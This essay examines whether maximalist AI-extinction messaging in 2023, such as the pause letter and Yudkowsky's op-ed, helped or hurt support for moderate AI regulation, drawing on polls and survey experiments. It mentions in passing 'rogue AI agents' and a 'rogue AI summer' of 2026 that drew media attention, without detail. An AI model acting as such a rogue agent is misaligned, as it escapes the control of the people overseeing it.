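# Did hardline AI risk messaging help or hurt modest AI regulation? The evidence from polls, experiments and policymakers

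## The 2023 warnings, the modest goals, and what would count as helping or hurting

AI risk advocacy tries to persuade the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave harm and should be restrained. For years, only a small circle of researchers and charities did this work. It entered mainstream politics in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and within weeks of the release of GPT-4, then the company's most capable model.

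Some advocates tell the public that AI will probably kill everyone and that governments must ban its development or halt it indefinitely. This is the maximalist, or hardline, message. Others have moderate policy goals and want development to continue under conditions such as safety standards, testing, licensing and disclosure. Since 2023, people who care about AI risk have argued over whether the hardliners make the moderates' work harder or easier. Some think that talk of the end of the world makes anyone who worries about AI look like a crank. Others think that mandatory testing will seem mild to a legislator who has just heard a demand for a worldwide ban.

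### Three texts from one spring

Three short texts set off most of this argument, and people often run them together.

The earliest warning came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, so the pause would not have affected existing products. On 31 March, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that it did not want a ban on AI research in general and that its request concerned only the very few companies able to build such systems.

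The signatories gave mixed reasons, asking about propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They did not estimate how likely any of these were, and they did not mention extinction. More than 31,000 people have signed.

On 29 March TIME published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California who had warned about superhuman AI for some twenty years. He called a six-month pause better than nothing but had declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He argued that engineers cannot read the huge arrays of numbers inside a modern AI system, and that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human life. In his view, a system far smarter than people and indifferent to them would use the world's matter for its own ends. Engineers in other fields learn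 from their failures, but he thought nobody would survive the first serious failure of such a system. He wrote that solving the problem could easily take thirty years. If anyone built such a system under anything like present conditions, he expected the likely result to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

His demands matched that estimate. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no end date and no exemption for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. At a White House briefing, a question about the op-ed drew laughter. Two days after publication, Yudkowsky added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and did not expect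 any government to adopt the plan. He thought the plan was the minimum that would work, not an opening bid to be negotiated down.

The last of the three, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May and is a single sentence. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, a law or an agency. The center, a non-profit in San Francisco, wanted to make it easier for people to talk about the most severe risks, and to show experts who took those risks seriously how many others did too. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

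### Claim, demand and tactics

A message can be extreme in its claim about the risk, the policy it demands, or the tactics its supporters use to press for that policy. The three texts differ considerably in their claims and demands but hardly at all in tactics.

| Text | Claim | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Loss of control is possible, among other harms | Six months or more without training beyond GPT-4, plus new regulation | Open letter |
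| TIME op-ed | Extinction is the likely outcome | Indefinite worldwide halt, with military enforcement if necessary | Magazine article |
| Center for AI Safety statement | Extinction is a risk that deserves priority | None | Public statement with well-known signatories |

Only the op-ed is fully maximalist. The May statement uses extinction framing, which presents AI mainly as a threat to human survival, with or without a policy proposal. The March letter uses pause framing, which proposes stopping some AI development, temporarily or indefinitely. A poll about a six-month pause therefore measures support for the letter's demand and gives little evidence of how people respond to warnings of extinction.

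The events of 30 May show how widely supporters of the same warning can differ in what they demand. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction sentence while running companies that trained ever larger models. On the same day, the Future of Life Institute endorsed the sentence in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) and added its own demands: international agreements, audits before large training runs, official pre-deployment approval modelled on American drug regulation, and a pause on systems well beyond existing ones.

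The airstrike line is the hardest to classify under this scheme. It belongs under demand because it describes what states would do to enforce a treaty, not what campaigners should do to get one, though it is easy to mistake for a violent tactic. Yudkowsky distinguished lawful from unlawful force in a note the day after publication. He returned to the distinction at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he argued that private violence could not achieve its purpose. If one researcher were stopped or one company ruined, he reasoned, others would buy the same chips and carry on, so a ban works only if it holds everywhere. He also complained that opponents had quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never wrote. The complaint seems fair, but it also suggests that the op-ed's influence is hard to measure, because some of the people it reached saw only the misquotation.

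### What the moderates wanted

"Hardline" and "moderate" describe messages better than they describe organisations. The pause letter also called for a list of ordinary regulatory measures, though people who supported only those measures could not sign it without endorsing the pause. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) expanded the list into seven recommendations that governments could adopt whether or not anybody paused. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before developers could deploy them. National agencies would require records of AI safety incidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for the damage those systems did, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Access to very large amounts of computing power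 would depend on a completed risk assessment.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that he would set up an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI efforts above a certain level of capability, as Understanding AI reported in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework based on a similar idea. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent body, test their models before release, and run incident-reporting programmes, and the body could audit them. The policy database AGORA, in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), lists the framework as an unenacted proposal.

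Four other senators later proposed a narrower plan. A release from Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described federal oversight of only the largest and most advanced models and would require their developers to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. The plan is a useful case because it combines a fairly alarming claim about risk with a moderate demand.

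Disclosure has got further, at least in the states. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that by mid-2026 California had a safety disclosure law and Illinois legislators had passed a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, while a federal bill was still pending. "Support for modest regulation" therefore covers support for several different policies. The same person can favour incident reports and oppose licences, and a hardline message could in principle help one of these and damage the other.

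### Helped or hurt, compared with what

A maximalist message helped if support for, say, mandatory testing is higher than it would have been at the same moment if nobody had published the message, and hurt if support is lower. The effect of the message is the difference between those two levels. The same definition works for outcomes more concrete than opinion, such as the number of testing laws on the books.

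S₀ is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe, so before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for testing rises from 60 per cent in March to 65 per cent in June, but that news about chatbots alone would have raised it to 70 per cent. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the message helped, when it actually left the moderates with five points less support than they would have had without it.

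The answer also depends on which messages we imagine removing. If only the op-ed had never appeared, there would still have been the pause letter. Removing all hardline messaging since 2023 is a much bigger change, and we can say much less with confidence about what would have happened.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) is a good example of the before-and-after argument. Six months after its letter, the institute credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk and listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls that showed wide concern. These events did follow the letter, but it is much less clear that the letter caused them. European legislators were already negotiating their law when the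 letter came out, and the British government published its own approach to AI on the day the news broke, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted at the time.

Events like these are confounders, meaning that they could have caused a change that someone wants to credit to the message. The two March texts also confound each other. The institute's letter is dated 22 March, but Yudkowsky wrote in his op-ed of 29 March that it had been "published today", and newspapers covered it on the 29th. A pollster who found a jump in public concern in April 2023 could not tell from the timing whether the letter, the op-ed or GPT-4 had caused it.

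Some events around the time of the letter may have been effects of it, though, rather than confounders. The Future of Life Institute noted in its FAQ that, in the same week, a Washington advocacy group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, called on governments to enact a global ethical framework for AI. The institute also said UNESCO was using the letter to press its case. If so, UNESCO's call was partly a result of the letter, and an analyst who subtracted it as an outside influence would understate the letter's effect.

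The same caution applies to the claim that the hardliners did damage. Two years after he proposed a licensing agency, Altman returned to the Senate and urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked for American innovation, which Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his earlier testimony. The timing is consistent with backlash, meaning opposition to modest rules caused by maximalist messages, but it is equally consistent with the influence of a new administration in Washington or OpenAI's commercial position.

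Traits, like events, can confound a comparison. People who choose to read an article about the end of the world may already have been anxious about technology, so that anxiety, rather than the article, could explain why their views differ from those of non-readers. Random assignment removes this problem. A researcher recruits a large group and randomly assigns each person to read either the warning or a neutral text. The two groups will then be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and even traits the researcher never thought to measure. If they answer differently about testing or licensing, the warning is the likely reason. The difference could still be due to chance, but larger groups reduce that doubt. When the whole study takes place inside a questionnaire, it is called a survey experiment.

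Assigning texts by coin toss gives a good estimate of S₁ − S₀ for people who read one text on a screen and answer questions minutes later. Researchers can't randomly assign op-eds to countries. Interviews with officials and the record of actual bills are much closer to the outcome that moderates care about, but they provide a much less clean comparison.

### Routes by which an effect could run

Even a well-measured effect needs an explanation, and there are at least six candidates.

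- A frightening message may raise the salience of AI, that is, how high it ranks among the problems people think about unprompted.
- It may persuade readers that the danger is real and the rules worth having, or strike them as so far-fetched that they trust the whole subject less.
- It may crowd out other worries, as the distraction hypothesis has it, so that people who think about extinction care less about the harms AI does already.
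- A call for a ban may make safety standards look reasonable by contrast, which would be a favourable case of what sociologists call the radical flank effect.
- Officials may open their doors to a subject that prominent people now discuss in public, or close them to one that could make them look foolish.
- Opponents of all AI regulation may take the most extreme quotations and use them against modest bills.

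Several of these can operate at once and have opposite effects. A total effect near zero could mean that nobody paid attention, or that a gain among voters cancelled a loss among legislators.

The effect on officials depends on the Overton window, the range of positions a person can voice in politics without losing standing. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, describes it as the range of thinkable thoughts in a society at a given time, with the things everyone takes for granted in the middle and the unthinkable outside. A popular position can still fall outside the window. Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that when she began, AI safety experts around her in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible politically, although the idea had polled well. Hardliners may widen the window by voicing positions outside it without losing standing. They may also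 lead politicians to associate similar but milder positions with eccentrics.

Elmore thinks the window has moved fast, and cites the former senator Mitt Romney, who in 2026 called extinction risk from AI the most urgent national priority. She may well be right, but her examples don't show why it moved, since AI systems also became far more capable over the same three years.

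## Polls before and after the TIME op-ed

Pollsters asked many questions about AI in the weeks after the TIME op-ed appeared on 29 March 2023, but few had asked the same questions beforehand, so most of these polls can't show whether the op-ed raised or lowered Americans' support for AI regulation. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, still describes comparable opinion data on AI as rare, because most surveys are snapshots.

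### What pollsters had asked beforehand

The most useful baseline for moderate policy goals is a telephone poll of 805 adults that Monmouth University (2023) ran from 26 to 30 January 2023. Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Fifty-five per cent were in favour and 41 per cent against. The margin of error was 5.7 points at the 95 per cent confidence level, so support in January could have been anywhere from about 49 to 61 per cent.

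Fifty-five per cent of Monmouth's respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 per cent in April 2015. That increase came before the three texts of spring 2023, so none of them can have caused it.

Between mid-January and early February, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) asked 4,000 Americans whether AI "requires careful management" (*Preliminary Survey Results*). Ninety-one per cent agreed, up from 83 per cent in 2018. This is not much use as a baseline, because hardly anyone would argue against careful management and 91 per cent leaves almost no room for an increase. The team also noted that such a question invites agreement.

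Small differences in what pollsters ask can affect results more than the news does. In November 2022 a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found 82 per cent support for government regulation of AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that advises charities and their funders. About two months later, Monmouth found 55 per cent support for a new federal agency to regulate AI. The gap is probably due to people who liked the general idea of regulation being less sure about a new agency, rather than a quarter of the country turning against regulation over that winter.

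Two organisations each asked a question in the same words before and after the op-ed appeared on 29 March. The Pew Research Center, a polling institute in Washington, regularly asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who chose "more concerned" rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Pew interviews thousands of people at a time, so chance can't explain a rise that large. But the two polls were eight months apart, and the question is about daily life rather than extinction or regulation.

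The other repeated question came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival. It asked people to name likely causes of human extinction and counted how many mentioned AI. Every other question had only a rough earlier match, or none.

| Question put to American adults | Before 29 March 2023 | Later in 2023 | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
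| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August) | Same |
| Names AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (December 2022) | 12% (April) | Same |
| Wants a federal agency to regulate AI | 55% (January) | 70% (April), 62% (September) | Similar |
| Fears that AI could threaten or end the human race | 55% (January) | 46% (April) | Different |
| Wants a six-month pause | No reading | 51% to 69% (April) | No comparison |

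The two pollsters in the fourth row worded their questions differently, so the nine-point drop is weak evidence that fear of extinction fell after the op-ed. Monmouth had asked about AI that "could eventually pose a threat" to human existence, while the April pollster, YouGov, asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is a stronger claim. YouGov also had 13 per cent in a "not sure" category, while Monmouth had almost nobody in one.

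### Support for a pause, and how far it depends on the question

On 3 April, five days after the op-ed appeared, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent supported it (41 per cent strongly and 28 per cent somewhat), 13 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were unsure. In the same poll, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

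YouGov introduced the question with a one-sentence summary of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for the pause, and quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov did not mention the op-ed or offer Yudkowsky's demand, an indefinite worldwide halt, as an option.

After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov asked about the pause again from 7 to 11 April, polling 1,000 adult citizens. It randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the question. One repeated the original wording, one added the critics' argument that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and one gave no arguments. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults later in April. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, briefly gave the view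 of other leaders who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer.

| How the question described the pause | When | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the letter, its 1,000 signatories and their fears | 3 April | 69% | 13% |
| Same words | 7–11 April | 61% | 19% |
| Adds the critics' case | 7–11 April | 60% | 20% |
| No arguments on either side | 7–11 April | 57% | 22% |
| Cites "some" leaders and others who disagree; neutral answer allowed | April | 51% | 25% |

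YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That may be right, but the test was too small to establish it. About 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is around 7.5 points. The test could easily have missed an effect of five points.

The drop from 69 to 61 per cent is more informative, because the same company asked the identical question about a week apart. The drop is larger than the sampling error of about five points. Publicity for the letter may have faded between the polls, or the change may have come from the second poll's design, which left out non-citizens and asked about the end of humanity before mentioning a pause. Whatever the cause, any effect of the op-ed on support for a pause would be hard to distinguish from swings of this size.

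Concern about extinction changed much less. When YouGov changed the order of its questions, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes, 46 per cent were still concerned. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (two-thirds each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent). Earlier in the questionnaire, only 43 per cent had said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, a figure that should logically be at least as high as the one for AI alone. YouGov took this as a sign that naming a specific danger makes people more likely to report concern about it.

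Rethink Priorities tried to separate this kind of prompted concern from ordinary worry by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Seventy-two per cent answered only a little or not at all. Nine per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. Asked to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. These results can be accurate even though another poll, taken within a few weeks of this one, found nearly half the country concerned about AI ending humanity.

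Later polls on a pause fall in the same range. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67 per cent in favour of pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until there are stronger regulations, with 16 per cent opposed. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such measures, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Both proposals are arguably tougher than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, since neither has a fixed end date. But results ranged from 51 to 69 per cent in April 2023 alone, so the later figures are not good evidence of a trend.

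### Support for an agency

Support for a pause is at best indirect evidence of support for moderate policies. A federal agency is much closer to what the moderates wanted. Monmouth found 55 per cent in favour of one in January. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question in April and found 70 per cent in favour and 21 per cent against, an apparent gain of 15 points in under three months.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 15-point gap between the two polls reflects a change in opinion. Monmouth telephoned its respondents, while Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and then adjusted the results statistically to match the population. The polls also differed on whether AI would do more good than harm. Nine per cent of Monmouth's respondents expected that it would, compared with 48 per cent of Rethink Priorities'. An op-ed warning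 that AI would kill everyone is very unlikely to have made Americans so much more hopeful about it. Rethink Priorities itself pointed to Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. If differences in method and wording can produce that 39-point gap, they could also account for the 15-point one.

In September 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy centre, asked 1,006 adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI, without mentioning the FDA. Sixty-two per cent were in favour and 38 per cent against, with no undecided answers in the published total. Excluding the 4 per cent who were undecided in Monmouth's January poll, for comparison, raises its support from 55 to 57 per cent. The gap of about five points is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is nearly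 seven, so the data are compatible with no change between January and September.

Another poll that summer, by the think tank AI Policy Institute, contrasted a federal agency with self-regulation by technology companies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*, 56 per cent of voters supported federal regulation and 14 per cent did not, while 82 per cent preferred to slow down AI development. The institute had no earlier figures for comparison.

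The three polls differ too much to show a trend, but support in each was at least as high as Monmouth's January figure. If that spring's hardline messages had made AI regulation look ridiculous to the general public, support should have been lower in at least one of the three.

### People who name AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory avoids some of the problems with prompting by asking people to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years. It counts a person as aware of the risk from AI if any of the three is AI or something close to it, such as robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology".

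More people choose AI when a poll lists it than name it unprompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question, and 9 per cent named AI. In 2023, about 17 per cent of Britons picked it from YouGov's list of possible causes. Some people may find the danger plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may fear looking silly if they raise it themselves.

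In the Observatory's American surveys, the share of people naming AI rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023. The Observatory called this growth of 178 per cent, but the April share was 1.78 times the December one, an increase of 78 per cent. The samples were small. Roughly 21 of about 300 people named AI in December, and 43 of about 350 did in April.

To find the sampling error of the rise, multiply each share by its complement (the share who did not name AI), divide by the sample size, add the two results and take the square root:

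√(0.069 × 0.931 / 300 + 0.123 × 0.877 / 350) ≈ 0.023

The standard error of the difference is 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 4.5 points (1.96 × 2.3). The rise was 5.4 points, so the range is from about 1 point to about 10. The rise was probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the formula assumes a random sample of Americans and the Observatory recruited English-speaking volunteers on Prolific.

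The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT had caused the rise, and at least 80 per cent of participants in each of its April groups knew of the chatbot. Its later readings, collected in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, were 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026.

The share went from 12 to 15 per cent between April 2023 and April 2024, a change well within sampling error. That year included the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the wide public argument that followed all three texts. The two later increases, of nine and ten points, are both larger than chance would normally produce. The Observatory tentatively attributes the most recent one to faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, which drew heavy media attention. If that is right, the behaviour of AI systems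 did more than advocacy to make people think of extinction, though nobody has tested the explanation.

Otto, who reported the December 2025 wave for the Observatory, wrote that people who name AI often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, as do some who don't name it. He gave no percentage, so it is unclear from the series whether support for a mandated pause rose along with awareness. He also thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

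### Why a national poll would miss the op-ed

Even if pollsters had asked the same question of similar national samples a week before and a week after the op-ed, they would probably have missed its effect. A national poll averages over all adults, and most adults never read any given article.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of adults read the op-ed and that it raised their support for mandatory testing from 60 to 70 per cent, which would be a remarkable result for a magazine article. If support among other adults stayed at 60 per cent, national support would rise by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, to 60.5 per cent.

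A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin on a change between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, because each poll has its own error. Polls of that size therefore couldn't reliably detect a half-point change. YouGov's 3 April poll was about twenty times as large, and its margin on a single result was still about 0.7 points. Reducing the margin on a change to half a point would require about 77,000 respondents before the op-ed and another 77,000 after.

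Many more people heard about the op-ed than read it. If another 40 per cent of adults heard about it second-hand and their support rose by 2 points, that would add 0.8 points to the national figure. The total rise would then be 1.3 points, still far too small for ordinary polls to detect. Readers alone could shift the national figure by 5 points only if every one of them switched from opposing mandatory testing to supporting it.

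The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the op-ed did harm. If it had disgusted its readers and lowered their support for modest regulation by 10 points, national support would have fallen by half a point, too little for a poll to detect. An effect of that size could still matter politically if the few people affected included senators and their staff, but polls of the general public include almost none of them.

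### What else changed

A shift in opinion large enough to show up in polls would therefore need a cause that reached far more people than the op-ed, and spring 2023 had several. ChatGPT had been available for only a few weeks when Pew and the Observatory ran their December polls. By late January, 60 per cent of Monmouth's respondents had heard of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and the pause letter followed in March, and the press covered them alongside the op-ed.

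Comparisons over a longer period have more confounders. AI systems became much more capable, and many more people used them at work. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to want regulation even if they have never heard of Yudkowsky.

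### The trend up to 2026

YouGov's repeated polling on its extinction question gives a rough picture of how concern has changed since the op-ed. The share of adults very or somewhat concerned was 46 per cent in April 2023 and 43 per cent in November, when YouGov asked 1,989 people. It had fallen to 36 per cent by the end of 2024, according to YouGov data reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. It then rose from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June, according to YouGov (2025), and reached 45 per cent in a YouGov (2026) survey run from 31 March to 2 April.

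After three years of warnings and rapid progress in AI, the figure was almost exactly where it had been in the week after the op-ed. Concern may have spiked in the spring of 2023, then faded before events revived it. But YouGov has no comparable figure from before the op-ed, so nobody can tell whether the first 46 per cent was a spike or the normal level. Although the total barely changed, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that liberals had become much more concerned since 2023 and conservatives had not.

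Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 28 points above YouGov's figure from that spring. At least part of the gap comes from how the polls were worded. As with Monmouth's question in 2023, "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "will cause the end of the human race", and 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents had answered "not sure". Some of the gap may be a real increase, since Quinnipiac carried out its poll after the summer's warnings about rogue AI agents, but it isn't possible to say how much without an earlier reading of Quinnipiac's question.

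Even now, much of this concern may be shallow. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues. Almost everyone who expected extinction ranked other problems higher. When another YouGov survey asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41 per cent were concerned. Much of the worry in AI polls may therefore be general unease about technology.

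Public support for regulating AI is high and, where the same pollster has asked twice, rising. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 per cent wanted less.

Support also remains high when pollsters mention that rules could slow AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63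 per cent. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered.

The public has not moved as far as the hardliners would like. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most people seem to want what the moderates have been asking for, or something a little stricter.

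### What rising support can rule out

Pollsters found public support for AI regulation level or rising between 2023 and 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the fear that hardline messages would discredit everyone who worries about AI, because a collapse in support should have shown up in the polls. The messages could have caused a large loss of support only if something else raised it by at least as much over the same period.

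Any hidden loss of support is also limited in size, because support cannot exceed 100 per cent. In September 2026, 86 per cent of American adults backed independent safety standards, so hardline messages can have reduced that support by at most 14 points, which assumes that every adult would otherwise have backed the standards. Realistically, the maximum is lower, because some people oppose any new regulation of business. On the broader question of whether AI should be more regulated, YouGov found 75 per cent support, so the limit is 25 points. These polls can't rule out a loss of five or even ten points on either question.

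The ceiling doesn't similarly limit how much the messages might have helped. Support for independent standards could have been far lower without them. It could also have been exactly the same, because ChatGPT, fears about jobs and the rogue agents of 2026 each gave people enough reason to want rules. Crediting the op-ed with the rise requires showing that these would not have produced it anyway. A national trend can't show that, because there is no comparison group of similar Americans who lived through the same three years without the warnings.

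## What reading an extinction warning does to support for regulation and a pause

Experiments can supply the comparison that national polls lack. Several teams have tested how readers respond to texts about extinction or catastrophe, including the TIME op-ed. Support for regulation or a pause usually rose in the studies that asked about it. But none measured how a maximalist message affects support for ordinary regulation, so any answer has to combine studies that each cover part of the question.

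### From fear to policy support

A warning can fail at several points before it changes what someone wants from government. The person has to come across it and take it in. It may then frighten them, but they can be frightened and still think the writer is exaggerating, so the credibility of the source matters too. Even someone who is frightened and convinced has little reason to support a rule unless they think it would reduce the danger.

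Researchers who study public campaigns call this last belief "efficacy". *To scare or not to scare?* (Maskell, 2022) reviewed the evidence on climate messages and found that fear works best alongside an explanation of what would help. This could be a problem for the op-ed. Readers who accept only that AI is dangerous may welcome almost any rule, but those who agree with Yudkowsky that nothing short of a worldwide halt would be enough may see little point in incident reports or licences.

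The way a story is told also affects how much fear it produces. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in which every story about AI harm raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about large numbers of people. Readers found the individual stories more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. Extinction is hard to present through an identifiable victim because it would affect everybody and hasn't happened.

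Greater concern doesn't always lead to support for rules. Roniger, whose experiment is the most useful one here, notes that Republicans perceive higher risks from AI but are less supportive of regulating it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly found in survey data that awareness of AI did not translate directly into support for legal rules. That support depended largely on whether people thought existing policy went far enough, but the data are correlational, and people who already want more rules will naturally call the present ones inadequate.

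Because a text can affect fear, credibility and efficacy in different directions, two very different texts can have the same total effect. Take a frightening article and a hopeful one, and compare their readers on seven-point scales. In this invented example, readers of the frightening article are 1 point more afraid, but they find it half a point less credible and are half a point less confident that regulation would work. If each point of fear, credibility or confidence adds 0.4 points to support for regulation, the difference in support between the two groups is:

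(1 × 0.4) − (0.5 × 0.4) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0

An experimenter who measured only support would conclude that tone made no difference, although the articles had worked in different ways.

### Fear and hope in a randomised experiment

Johanna Roniger ran an experiment much like this for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. She wrote all three to keep them comparable.

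The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 per cent of its readers rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect on perceived risk.

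Roniger measured support for regulation by reusing the Rethink Priorities question about an FDA-style agency. Readers of all three articles were significantly more supportive than the control group. The hope article's readers had the highest average support, but the differences among the three articles were not significant. Fear still seemed to help, because more frightened people tended to be more supportive of an agency. The hope article apparently did as well because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work.

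The results for a six-month pause were different. The fear article had the strongest effect, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. That makes sense if people see a pause as a fallback for when no better protection is ready, because reading about promising safety work would then give them less reason to want one.

The frightening article helped the moderates compared with no article, but compared with the hopeful article, it gave them no detectable advantage and mainly increased support for a pause. An advocate deciding which of the two to publish would care about the comparison with the hopeful article. The comparison with no article is more relevant to whether the op-ed hurt moderate regulation, unless TIME would otherwise have run a more hopeful article.

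The articles may not have worked equally well, even though the experiment found no significant difference among them. An even split would put about 300 people in each group. On a yes-or-no question with support near 70 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 7 points. The fear article could have been several points better or worse than the hope article at winning support for regulation without the difference being statistically significant.

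Roniger's explanation of why the articles worked is also less certain than her finding that they did. She could randomize which articles people read but not the emotions they felt. People who felt more fear may have been more inclined to support regulation anyway, so the link between fear and support may not be causal.

It was also her first study of this kind, and she thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, twenty tests of effects that don't exist will produce about one false positive on average. She had only one article for each tone, and Roniger agreed that the articles differed in ways other than emotion. She found it hard to make solid recommendations from the experiment alone.

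### Tests with the op-ed itself

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items on American volunteers, about 50 for each item. One was Yudkowsky's op-ed, which makes this the most direct evidence on a fully maximalist text. The Observatory asked people for their views before and after they read or watched their item, but it had no control group.

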